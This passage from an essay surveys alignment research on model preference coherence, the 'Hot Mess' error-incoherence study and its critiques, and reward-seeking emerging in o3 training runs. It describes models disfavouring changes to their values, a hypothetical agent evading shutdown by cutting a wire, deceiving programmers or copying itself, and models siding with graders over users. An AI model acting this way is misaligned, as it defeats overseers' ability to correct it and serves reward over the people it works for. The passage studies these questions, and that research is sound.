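Larger models fitted this description better. If a model chose at random, a quarter of sets of three outcomes would produce a cycle like the one with the pizzas. For the largest models, the rate was below 1%. Their utilities for gambles were also closer to the average utility of the possible results than those of smaller models. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

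Mazeika and colleagues also asked about futures in which a model's preferences had reversed. Larger models ranked these futures lower when a strong preference was reversed. This fits the old prediction that coherent agents protect their goals, but Mazeika and colleagues say it doesn't show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

The method can't answer Thornley's question about completeness. The models had to choose A or B, so a preferential gap and indifference could look the same. A better test would be to improve one option slightly and check whether the model's choice changes.

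The results also depend on the wording of the prompt. In one experiment, GPT-4o seemed to value one Japanese life as much as about 6 American lives. A critic reran it with a prompt that made clear that the people in the rejected option would die, and the ratio fell to about 1.7. Mazeika replied that the original question was meant to test which news about the world the model would prefer. He agreed that the models don't have a single utility function, and said that letting them reason first brought the ratios much closer to 1.

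Both sides of the debate over shards can use these findings. The largest models have very consistent preferences when the questions are all asked in the same way, which is hard to reconcile with a loose collection of habits. But the strengths of those preferences change a great deal when the questions are asked differently, as the dog-and-diamond agent's rates do between the kennel and the mine. All these experiments measured what models wrote in answer to questions, not what they did when they could affect the outcome.

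### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at the mistakes models make when they attempt the same task repeatedly. They split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from each other. Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance. It is 0 for a model that always gives the same wrong answer and 1 for a model whose errors all come from variance.

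Hägele and colleagues usually took at least 30 samples per question, on tests of science, general knowledge, software repair and safety. The longer models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of error that came from variance. Longer attempts were also less consistent than shorter attempts at the same question, so the difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain the pattern.

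In the Qwen3 family, larger models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions, but equally or slightly less consistent on the hardest ones. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that minimizes a mathematical function step by step. Bias fell faster than variance as the networks grew, so they seemed to learn the right objective sooner than they learned to follow it consistently.

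Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that their measure, error-incoherence, has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. It is the share of a model's error that comes from variance rather than bias. For example, a weak model might have a squared bias of 0.3 and a variance of 0.1, while a strong one has 0.001 and 0.009. The strong model makes far smaller errors, but its error-incoherence is 90%, against 25% for the weak one. One of the "Hot Mess" paper's authors accepted that "coherence" was a confusing name for what they had measured, and that some of the writing had overstated what it meant for alignment.

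According to *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, some of the results fit an explanation unrelated to the models tested. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure groups together failures with different causes and remedies.

The measure is also difficult to apply to shutdown. An agent might cut the wire to its shutdown button on one attempt, mislead the programmers on the next, and copy itself to another computer on the third. If the experimenters recorded its actions, it would look inconsistent, even though every attempt served the same goal. Hägele and colleagues mostly used tasks with a known right answer and acknowledge that finding hidden goals is a separate problem. They also expect bias to dominate when developers train a capable model on a badly specified objective, which is the case the no-go theorems are about.

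The two studies are compatible, because a model can rank outcomes consistently when asked about them and still carry out a long task differently each time. Developers are working hard to make models more reliable on long tasks, so it seems unwise to rely on this inconsistency for safety.

### Training that teaches models to seek reward

Newer evidence also challenges the slogan that reward is not the optimization target. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in the run sided more with the grader.

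Shard theory can accommodate this. Working out what the grader wants and doing it is a computation that leads to reward, so reinforcement should strengthen it like any other. Turner claimed only that training need not produce an agent that seeks reward, which is compatible with some training producing one.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) offers a mathematical framework for why traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. This prediction fits shard theory less well.

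Suppose training contains 10,000 rewarded attempts, spread evenly over 10 environments. A habit that helps in only one environment is reinforced at most 1,000 times. With 1,000 environments, it is reinforced at most 10 times. A strategy that works everywhere can be reinforced 10,000 times in either case. Developers train general-purpose models on very varied tasks, so these models may end up with fewer local shards, and more general ones, than the example of dogs and diamonds suggests.

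A model that seeks its grader's approval would leave its shutdown button alone whenever it expected a grader to reward that. Its behavior without a grader is less clear. Ngo argues that the goal of getting reward is poorly defined once training has ended, and expects further simplification to push an AI towards goals that also make sense outside training. Christiano suggests that an AI could instead care about the reward it would get if the current episode became training data. Such an AI might keep behaving as if someone were grading it, even when it was nearly certain that nobody was.
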